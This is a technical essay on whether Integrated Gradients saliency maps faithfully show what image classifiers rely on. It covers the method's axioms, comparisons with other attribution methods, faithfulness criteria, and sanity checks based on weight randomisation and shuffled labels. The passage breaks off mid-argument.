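# Do Integrated Gradients maps show what a vision model relies on?

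## What Integrated Gradients computes

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains an individual output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number, called its attribution, that represents that part's share in the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on networks that recognise objects, grade eye disease, classify questions, translate text and screen molecules. When the input is an image, its parts are pixels, and their attributions can be displayed as a second image, called a saliency map, in which the pixels with the highest attributions are brightest. Critics doubt that this map shows what the network relied on, and much of their case depends on details of the calculation.

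An image classifier is a network that gives an image a score for each class on a fixed list. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), a forerunner of the 2017 paper, uses Inception, a 22-layer classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Inception's input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Its last step, the softmax, turns the raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. To explain a prediction, we pick a class, usually the predicted one, and treat the network as a function $F$ from the input values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to that class's score.

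### Gradients and saturation

The gradient of $F$ at an image is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial F / \partial x_i$. Each derivative measures how fast the output changes when one input value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradients take little compute, because the software that trains networks calculates them anyway.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turned the gradient into a saliency map. The paper starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of a weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the score. The map assigns each pixel the largest absolute derivative among its three colour values.

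The approximation holds only near the image, so the pixels with high gradients may not be the ones the network relies on. Inception labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network used those regions, Sundararajan and colleagues blackened them and ran the image again. The label stayed the same and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the gradient had marked pixels that the network did not need.

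They attributed the problem to saturation. Small changes to many images hardly affect the output, so the gradient carries little information about how the network produced it. They took thirty random ImageNet photographs and raised the brightness of each from black to normal. The winning score levelled off in every case, usually at about a fifth of normal brightness.

A network with one input shows the same failure in miniature. Let

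$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the most common building block of image networks. This function equals $x$ as long as $x$ is below 1, and from there on it stays at 1. Now compare the input $x = 2$ with a starting point of $x = 0$. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and the single input must be responsible, since there is nothing else. But at $x = 2$ the function is flat. Its gradient is zero, and a gradient map would give the only feature in the problem no importance at all.

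### The formula

IG repairs this by looking at the gradient along the whole way to the input and not just at the end. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. The 2017 paper uses a black image, a choice with consequences of its own. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

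The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ describes a straight line of inputs from the baseline, at $\alpha = 0$, to the image, at $\alpha = 1$. The inputs in between are blends of the two. With a black baseline, they are the same photograph at increasing brightness. The integral averages the derivative of the model's output with respect to feature $i$ along this line. Multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$, the feature's change from its baseline value, converts this average rate of change into an amount of output.

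In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the line consists of the points $2\alpha$. The derivative of $f$ is 1 on the first half of the line, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

On a colour image, the formula yields three attributions per pixel, one for each colour channel. Sundararajan and colleagues add them up and display the result, for instance by scaling the brightness of the original pixels. They made a similar map for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions, positive around the rim and negative inside, and they concluded that the network attends to the boundary of a lesion. This use of the method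 is typical, and later critics attack the inference from the map to the network.

The formula leaves open which number to use as $F$. The 2017 paper defines $F$ as an output between 0 and 1, such as a softmax score. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, a 2026 paper on path-based attribution, uses the raw class score from before the softmax. It says this is standard practice because raw scores avoid saturation. However, they avoid only the saturation that the softmax causes. In the brightness experiment, Inception's raw scores also levelled off, as did the activity of its inner layers.

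### Approximating the integral

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a large network, so programs replace it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points on the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

With five steps, the points for the one-input network are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The derivative is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the attribution is 0.8. The attribution is 0.96 with 25 steps and about 0.99 with 101.

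Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, whose output curves more sharply along the path. The exact attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so they recommend taking more steps if the sum of the computed attributions is far from that total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) supports this check by proving that the gap between the two sums equals the error of the numerical integration. With five steps in the example, both the gap and the error are 0.2.

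The check only tests the total. If the sum overrates one pixel and underrates another by the same amount, the gap is zero but the map is still wrong. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) also examines single contributions, for a related method that divides the change in output among 16,384 routes through an image network. On 1,012 images with a black baseline, the gap in the total was already below 1% of the output change at 8 steps. The ranking of the top routes took longer to settle, but at 64 steps it overlapped by more than 0.9 with the ranking at 512 steps on the vast majority of images. Numerical error is therefore a minor concern for a network of that kind. A small gap indicates that the program has computed the integral properly, but doesn't show whether the integral is the right thing to compute.

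### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at this integral after first looking for an experiment that would tell good attributions from bad ones. In every test they could think of, they could not tell whether a strange result came from the altered images, from a network that behaves strangely, or from the attribution method. So they wrote down properties that any sound method should have, called them axioms, and looked for a method that has them. Below, $A_i(x, x', F)$ is the attribution that a method gives to feature $i$.

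- Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution: if $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(x, x', F) \neq 0$. Conversely, a feature on which the function does not depend at all must get zero: if $\partial F/\partial x_i = 0$ everywhere, then $A_i(x, x', F) = 0$.
- Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function, however different they are inside: if $F(z) = G(z)$ for all $z$, then $A_i(x, x', F) = A_i(x, x', G)$.
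- Linearity requires that a weighted sum of two networks gets the weighted sum of their attributions: $A_i(x, x', aF + bG) = a\,A_i(x, x', F) + b\,A_i(x, x', G)$.
- Completeness requires that the attributions account for the whole change in output: $\sum_i A_i(x, x', F) = F(x) - F(x')$.

The first half of sensitivity rules out the plain gradient's failure at $x = 2$. Implementation invariance keeps attributions from depending on accidents of training, which can produce different internal weights for the same function. Linearity preserves any additive structure of the model in the attributions. Completeness puts attributions in units of the output score, so an attribution of 0.2 means 0.2 of the score. This let Sundararajan and colleagues report, for example, that pairs of bonded atoms supplied 46% of the molecule network's prediction score. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn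 about the network from this kind of accounting.

IG satisfies all four. It is implementation invariant because it uses only gradients of the function, which are the same for every implementation, and it is linear because differentiation and integration are. A feature that the function ignores gets zero attribution because its derivative is zero all along the line. Completeness follows from the chain rule. Along the line from baseline to image, $F$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives $F(x) - F(x')$. Each term of the sum integrates to one feature's attribution, so the attributions add up to this difference. Completeness implies the remaining half of sensitivity. If only one feature differs from its baseline value, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ makes every other attribution zero, so that feature's attribution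 equals the entire difference.

The definition of IG has a small technical gap. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out that for $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG has no value.

The axioms made a strong case for IG in 2017 because competing methods violated them. Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, fail sensitivity. DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, fail implementation invariance. The paper shows two networks with identical outputs for which these two methods give different attributions. IG was also easy to use, because it works on an unmodified network and needs only a loop around a gradient call that every deep learning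 library provides.

The 2017 paper also makes a uniqueness claim. A path method integrates the gradient along some path from baseline to input, straight or not. The paper states that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second half of sensitivity, and that among them only the straight line treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the first of these statements is false as it stands. The statement relies on a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its users, which assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, and without the economists' restrictions, a path that doubles back on itself also satisfies the axioms, although the theorem was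 supposed to exclude it.

The problem can be fixed. Lundstrom and colleagues add the axiom that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls on the way to the input. The only methods left are then averages over paths that never double back. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved that several sets of axioms each single out IG. This is good evidence that IG is a natural member of its family, but weaker evidence that the family is the right one, because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, each such proof fixes in advance the class of methods under comparison. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) go further in their review of the field, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, writing that the axioms are necessary but may not be enough to make an explanation useful.

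### Methods that serve as comparisons

Experiments on IG nearly always run it beside other methods, and five of them come up again and again.

- Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input value itself, $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.
- SmoothGrad, a proposal by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the image many times over and averages the gradient maps of the noisy copies.
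- Guided Backpropagation, which goes back to Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the image.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops at the last layer that still has a spatial layout, weights that layer's feature maps by their average gradients and adds them up into a coarse heat map of the regions that favour the class.
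- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, builds on the Shapley value of game theory, which switches features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

The Shapley value is also complete, but it can divide the same output differently from IG. Suppose $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always smaller, so it alone sets the output, and IG assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Under the Shapley value, whichever feature moves second produces the whole rise. Each feature moves second in one of the two orders, so each receives ½. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

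## What "functionally grounded" means, and how the objection runs

The choice between IG and the Shapley value is subjective only if the axioms are the sole constraint. Critics of saliency maps also require a map to be functionally grounded, meaning that it reflects what the model's output depends on. A map that marks a dog's ears meets this standard only if the ears affect the score for "dog".

Most papers call the property faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. The paper notes that other authors use "fidelity" and "completeness" as synonyms, although the completeness axiom that IG satisfies is a different property. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives a stricter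 definition for images, in which an explanation should identify all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

The term is easy to confuse with "functionally-grounded evaluation". *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses that phrase for evaluation that relies on a formal measure instead of human participants. The phrase describes how researchers test an explanation, whereas the objection to IG concerns whether the explanation is right about the network. For example, measuring how far a map overlaps with the outline of a dog is functionally-grounded evaluation, but the overlap may reveal little about what the network used.

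### Plausibility and localisation

Plausibility is how sensible a map looks to a person. A doctor will find a map plausible if it highlights a tumour, but Poolpol and colleagues point out that the structure of the image, its preprocessing or the design of the network can also make the map overlap with the tumour. A faithful map can look senseless if the network relies on something irrelevant to the disease.

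Poolpol and colleagues' own experiment shows that maps can agree on a lesion and still differ in how well they identify what the network relies on. Their network sorted breast MRI scans into lesion-free, benign and malignant. On a malignant example, every method that explains a particular class highlighted the lesion. They then removed patches of the test images in order of the maps' scores and averaged the network's confidence along the way. A lower average means that the map had found patches the network relied on. Grad-CAM averaged 0.336, its variant HiResCAM 0.417 and a random order 0.512. The experiment did not include IG.

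Localisation is agreement between a map and the location of the object or diseased tissue in the image. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) treats it as a separate dimension from faithfulness. Researchers like localisation because they only need a mask, a hand-drawn outline of the relevant region, to measure it.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) uses masks to test whether larger networks yield better maps. Cedro and Chlebus trained or fine-tuned eleven image classifiers, from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to a vision transformer with 302.8 million, on each of three datasets: chest X-rays with COVID-19 infections, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays with pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). They made maps with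 IG and four other methods. Their first score is the share of the $K$ pixels with the highest attributions that fall inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels the mask covers.

Network size made little difference, with mostly negligible to small effects. Of 90 comparisons within families of networks, 48 showed no significant difference. A smaller network matched or beat the largest in 31, and the largest did best in 11.

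The IG scores are easier to interpret when compared with the share of the image that the mask covers, which is the average score of a random ranking of pixels. The last column gives the AUC, which measures classification performance and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Collection | Image area inside the mask | IG's top pixels inside the mask, range over the networks | AUC of the networks |
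|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 20.1–23.5% | 0.98–1.00 |
| Pets | 29.7% | 32.8–35.8% | 0.85–1.00 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 1.8–3.2% | 0.77–0.87 |

IG's maps beat chance by a few percentage points at most, even for networks that classify almost perfectly. There are two possible explanations. The network may use the marked region while the map highlights something else, or the network may use something outside the region and the map correctly highlights it. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that scores on pneumothorax may be near zero because the networks rely on confounders or imaging artefacts, and they caution that relevant cues can lie outside a mask. But a map unrelated to the network would also score near zero on pneumothorax, because the masks are so small.

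Comparing methods on the same network removes part of the ambiguity. What the network relies on is then fixed, so any difference in scores must come from the methods. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, 45.8% of Grad-CAM's top pixels fell on the pet, compared with 35.8% of IG's. This gap favours Grad-CAM only if the network relies mainly on the animal, and Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that smooth, coarse maps may have an advantage when masks are large.

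Their second score is the average of the share of positive attribution that lies inside the mask and the share of negative attribution that lies outside it. IG scored between 0.495 and 0.504 throughout, almost the same as a random map, which scores 0.5. But a map can score 0.5 without being random. If all the attribution, positive and negative, falls inside the mask, the first share is 1 and the second is 0, so the average is 0.5. The score would penalise the IG map of the diseased retina in this way, because the lesions contain both positive and negative attribution.

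A localisation score thus depends on two unknowns: what the network uses and whether the map shows it. Cedro and Chlebus show that larger networks do not reliably produce maps that agree better with human outlines. Their localisation scores do not show whether the larger networks' maps are more or less faithful.

### The argument against IG

The objection, set out by its premises, runs as follows:

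- A saliency map is useful as an explanation only if it reflects what the network relies on.
- Reliance has consequences that researchers can test.
- IG's maps fail the tests.
- The axioms that IG satisfies do not make up for the failure.

If all four hold, an IG map is poor evidence of what a network relies on, however sensible it looks.

The premise about usefulness holds for the purposes people usually have in mind. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who looks for the spurious feature behind an error. An unfaithful map would lead the clinician to trust the wrong grounds and the developer to correct the wrong thing. One exception is a doctor who only wants a pointer to suspicious tissue. That doctor needs a map that is right about the patient, so localisation is the better standard. Sundararajan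 and colleagues, however, used their retina map to draw a conclusion about the network, which requires a faithful map.

Critics derive four testable consequences from reliance:

- Dependence on learned weights. What a network relies on is a result of its training, so the map should change when someone replaces the trained weights with random ones.
- Effects of removal. Replacing highly scored pixels should change the output more than replacing pixels with low scores.
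- Recovery of a known cue. If an experimenter plants a cue in the training data and confirms that the network uses it, the map should mark the cue.
- Correct inference about counterfactual behaviour. Someone who knows the attributions should be able to tell, better than by guessing, what the model would output if a given feature of the image were different.

These consequences differ in strength. Dependence on the weights is a weak requirement, since a map could change completely with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Forecasting counterfactual behaviour well is a much stronger one, and a single number per pixel may not be able to meet it. Failing the first test is therefore more serious, because a map that doesn't depend on the weights cannot explain what the network has learned, while a map that forecasts badly may still be right about something else.

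The remaining premise concerns the axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* emphasises that completeness is a theorem about IG and holds for any dataset or architecture. The critic can object that completeness therefore cannot distinguish a good map from a meaningless one, since IG is also complete for a network with random weights. When two methods disagree, however, the survey considers it usually ill-posed to ask which is correct, because that amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. On that view, IG cannot be wrong, and another method only defines importance differently.

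This reply works against a critic who believes every pixel has one true attribution, but it is weaker against someone who only asks whether the output drops when the marked pixels are turned black. Running the network on the altered image answers that question, and the choice of axioms can't change the result. Whether a drop in the output is the right thing to look for is still open, and depends on what it means for a network to rely on a feature.

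### Two functions that put "relies" to the test

Take two inputs, both equal to 1, with a baseline of 0 for each. The inputs could stand for the ears and the muzzle of a dog, with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden. Removing an input means setting it to 0. Now consider two models:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2, \qquad G(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 .$$

When each input is 0 or 1, $F$ computes "or", so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. $G$ computes "and", so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

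The straight line from the baseline to the input consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which equals $1 - \alpha$ on this line, and the derivative of $G$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$. The attributions of $x_1$ are therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for } F, \qquad \int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for } G .$$

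By symmetry, $x_2$ gets the same. IG assigns 0.5 to each input in both models, although the models respond to removal in opposite ways.

| | $F$ ("or") | $G$ ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Output after removing either input | 1 | 0 |
| Output after removing both | 0 | 0 |
| IG attributions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Whether $F$ relies on $x_1$ depends on what reliance means. If it means that the output would drop without the feature, $F$ does not rely on $x_1$, because $x_2$ keeps the output at 1. By the same test, $F$ does not rely on $x_2$ either, and it would be odd to conclude that the output relies on nothing. If reliance means that the feature is enough to produce the output, $F$ relies on each input. For $G$, each input is necessary but neither is enough, so $G$ relies on each input under the first definition and on neither under the second.

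IG's score of 0.5 does not correctly predict the effect of removing one input, since it is too high by 0.5 for $F$ and too low by 0.5 for $G$. But the scores are faithful in other senses. They add up to 1, which is the drop in output from removing both inputs, and they correctly rank the two inputs as equal. If the models had a third input that they ignored, IG would give it zero. Each score is also the average of an input's effect when the other input is present and its effect when the other is absent. In $F$, removing $x_1$ has no effect when $x_2$ is present and lowers the output by 1 when $x_2$ is absent, while in $G$ the reverse is true.

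A different integral would not help. To predict the effect of removing a single input correctly, a method would have to assign 0 and 0 for $F$, and 1 and 1 for $G$. These scores sum to 0 and 2, but completeness requires a sum of 1. Any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable inputs alike, including the Shapley value, must assign 0.5 to each input in both cases. The critic will say that identical scores for opposite behaviour are useless to anyone who wants to know what the model would do without the ears. A defender can answer that IG divides up a total and was never presented as a forecast. Both are right about the arithmetic, but they disagree about what a reader may take an attribution to mean.

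The "or" pattern also occurs inside networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two internal nodes that each copy the input, either of which is enough to produce the output. If we only compare outputs on unmodified inputs, we can explain the model by either node or by both. The paper recommends reporting that either pathway suffices. Interventions on single nodes resolve this ambiguity, because they show that the other node can still produce the output.

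### Whether the senses can be ranked or combined

Researchers have turned the various senses of reliance into formal criteria. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the predicted class and let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation selects, for instance those with the highest attributions. Write $x^R$ for the input with only those features kept and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with those features removed. Two criteria, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text, are

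$$\mathrm{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \mathrm{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the selected features alone should preserve the score, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them should lower it. If an explanation selects only $x_1$, both values are 0 for the "or" model, so sufficiency is perfect and comprehensiveness is the worst possible. For the "and" model, both values are 1, so comprehensiveness is perfect and sufficiency is the worst possible.

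A third criterion, infidelity, applies to the attributions themselves. It subtracts a perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the actual change in the score with the change that the attributions $\phi$ predict:

$$\mathrm{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

For both two-input models, IG has an infidelity (lower is better) of 0.25 if the perturbations remove one input at a time and 0 if they remove both together. So even with a single criterion, an evaluator can reach opposite verdicts depending on which perturbations they pick.

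Shanklin and colleagues prove that no two of these three criteria always rank explanations the same way. Their proof uses one model with four on-off features. With all four on, the model's score is 20, and removing a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three sets of attributions, and for sufficiency and comprehensiveness they select the two features with the highest attributions.

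| Attributions | Selected features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each row is the best on a different criterion. The attributions in the top row exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only features 1 and 2 preserves just 1 of the 20 points. The reversals come from the way the features interact, and they occur even though switching a feature on never lowers the model's score.

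The theorem shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they do in image classifiers. It also doesn't rule out combining the criteria into one measure, but the ranking then depends on the weights. In the table, the middle row beats the bottom one by 1 point on sufficiency and loses by 4 on comprehensiveness, so it comes out ahead only if sufficiency has more than four times the weight. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the weights, but they don't prove that any one weighting is correct.

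Some senses can be ranked by strength. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, call an explanation sufficient if every input that contains the selected part gets the same label. Deletion sufficiency is strictly weaker, since it only requires that the label stay the same when the rest of the input is deleted. In the "or" model, $x_1 = 1$ is sufficient in the strong sense because the output stays at 1 whatever the value of $x_2$. The paper also shows that a sufficient explanation always exists for images of a fixed size, if only because the whole image qualifies. Selecting the whole image passes the strict test but doesn't tell the reader which parts the model relies on.

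*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. For two interchangeable features, a stable and complete ranking has an expected error of at least one half. The conflict is between faithfulness and stability across models, so the theorem does not establish how different tests of one map relate to each other.

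In practice, criteria often disagree, though not always for deep reasons. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, compared how several faithfulness metrics rank explanation methods. One metric correlated moderately with others, at about 0.5 to 0.65, and two did not correlate with any. Those two were also unreliable at telling methods apart, so noise may account for part of the disagreement. Poolpol and colleagues found that results also depend on how patches are removed. Every method came within 0.01 of a random order when they blacked out patches, but all methods clearly beat random when they instead blocked the patches inside the network's attention computation.

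Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement with parts that each criterion fills in differently. They rewrite eight criteria in a common form with three such parts: which altered inputs to compare, what response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to aggregate the results. In this form, all eight test an explanation against the model's behaviour and differ only in what they take the explanation to claim. This finding is partly a result of their selection, because they only include criteria that compare the score at the input with scores at altered inputs. Their framework excludes tests that change the network itself, such as retraining it after removal or randomising its weights. It also excludes a rival idea they mention, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it.

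An example from lending shows how the purpose can affect the choice. In the United States, a lender who turns down an applicant has to state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method with a single baseline gives 2 to each of the interacting factors, and IG would do the same for a score of the form $4x_1x_2 + 3x_3 + 2.5x_4$. A notice with two reasons then lists the late payments and the inquiries, even though correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one would fix this notice, but it fails if either interacting factor is enough to trigger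 the penalty. When both are present, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns zero to each.

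## Whether the map depends on what the network has learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. Both tests compare the resulting maps with those of the properly trained network. If a method's maps barely change, the researchers consider it unfit for finding errors in a model or for explaining how images relate to labels, even if the maps look attractive.

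### Randomising the weights

The weight test starts with a trained network and a saliency map for one image. Adebayo and colleagues replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and make a new map for the same image. They then randomise each layer below it in turn, making a new map each time, until every layer is random. They call this cascading randomisation. In a variant, they randomise a single layer and keep the trained weights everywhere else to test how much the map depends on that layer.

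They used three kinds of network. The largest was Inception v3, a later version of the classifier in the camera example, which they randomised block by block in 17 steps. The others were a small convolutional network, which slides filters across the image, and a small fully connected network, whose first layer links every unit to every pixel. They trained both small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). On MNIST, the two networks classified 99.2% and 98.7% of the test images correctly.

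To compare two maps, they used four measures:

- The unsigned Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs. It is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.
- The signed Spearman rank correlation does the same with the signs left in.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the local patterns of two pictures, one small window at a time.
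- The HOG measure correlates the maps' histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each patch.

They also checked that the measures don't give high scores by chance. When they compared IG maps with pure noise, all four averages were below 0.005.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed on any network, however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The maps from the trained network and from a copy with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

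The results for IG depended on the measure. In the Inception v3 example, a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape remained recognisable in the IG map after the researchers had randomised several blocks. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG measures also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On this last measure, IG's curve for Inception v3 coincided with that of the plain gradient, which the researchers judged to have passed the test. Gradient times input gave similarly mixed results. When the researchers randomised single layers, the structure of the image again remained visible in both methods' maps.

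The signed numbers in an IG map depend on the network's weights, but a viewer may see the same bird in the picture whether or not the network has learned to recognise birds. Adebayo and colleagues therefore gave IG a mixed result. They described a "visual perception versus ranking dichotomy" and warned against judging such maps by eye.

### Training on shuffled labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues wanted a network that had learned the wrong thing, so they shuffled the labels of the training images. A picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained the small networks until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The networks could only do this by memorising, since the labels had nothing to do with the images, and on new images they did no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues then made maps for the same test images with these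 networks and with networks trained on the true labels.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With IG, many scores changed sign, but the digit was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the IG map for a legitimate explanation.

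On MNIST, the IG map could hardly have looked different. The image background and the baseline are both black, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every background pixel, and attributions can only fall on the strokes of the digit, whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues noted that the effect was particularly strong for such sparse images, though they saw something similar on Fashion MNIST.

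This also limits what we can learn from the test about IG on digits. A network that has memorised shuffled labels still has to get its information from the strokes, because the image contains nothing else. A map that highlights the strokes therefore correctly shows where the information comes from, but it is misleading to take it as evidence that the network recognises the digit.

### Why the image shows through

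Let $\bar g_i$ be the average derivative along the line from the baseline to the image. The IG formula is then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\bar g_i .$$

The network affects the IG map only through $\bar g_i$. The other factor depends only on the image and the baseline, so it is the same for a trained network and a random one. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model, $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $\bar g_i$ is the weight $w_i$. If the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise, but the IG map is a noisy version of the image.

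A small example shows how this affects the similarity scores. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black, and the baseline is also black. IG gives those eight pixels an attribution of zero for any network. The other two might get attributions of 3 and 1 for one network and 1 and 2 for another, which reverses their order.

For the rank correlation, we rank the ten scores of each network from lowest to highest. The eight zeros share the average of ranks 1 to 8, which is 4.5, and the two bright pixels get ranks 9 and 10. The mean rank is 5.5, so the zeros lie 1 below it and the bright pixels 3.5 and 4.5 above it. The correlation is

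$$\frac{8 \cdot (-1)^2 + 2 \cdot 4.5 \cdot 3.5}{8 \cdot (-1)^2 + 4.5^2 + 3.5^2} = \frac{39.5}{40.5} \approx 0.975 .$$

The two maps look almost identical by this measure, although they share only the positions of the black pixels. If we exclude those pixels, the correlation is −1.

Now suppose the first network's scores stay at 3 and 1, but the second network's signs are random, so its scores are (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) or (−1, −2) with equal probability. The signed rank correlations are 0.975, 0.111, −0.111 and −0.975, which average zero. Reversing all the signs of one map reverses the correlation, so the average would be zero even if the two networks' attributions had the same size at every pixel. The signed measure is therefore no better as a summary.

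Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of IG, replied to the criticism in a 2018 note. They objected that the comparison ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels whose attribution is zero because of the choice of baseline. The example supports both objections, since the apparent agreement disappears when the signs are kept or the black pixels are left out.

Leaving out black pixels would not solve the problem for photographs, because differences in brightness have a weaker version of the same effect. Taking logarithms of the sizes turns the product into a sum:

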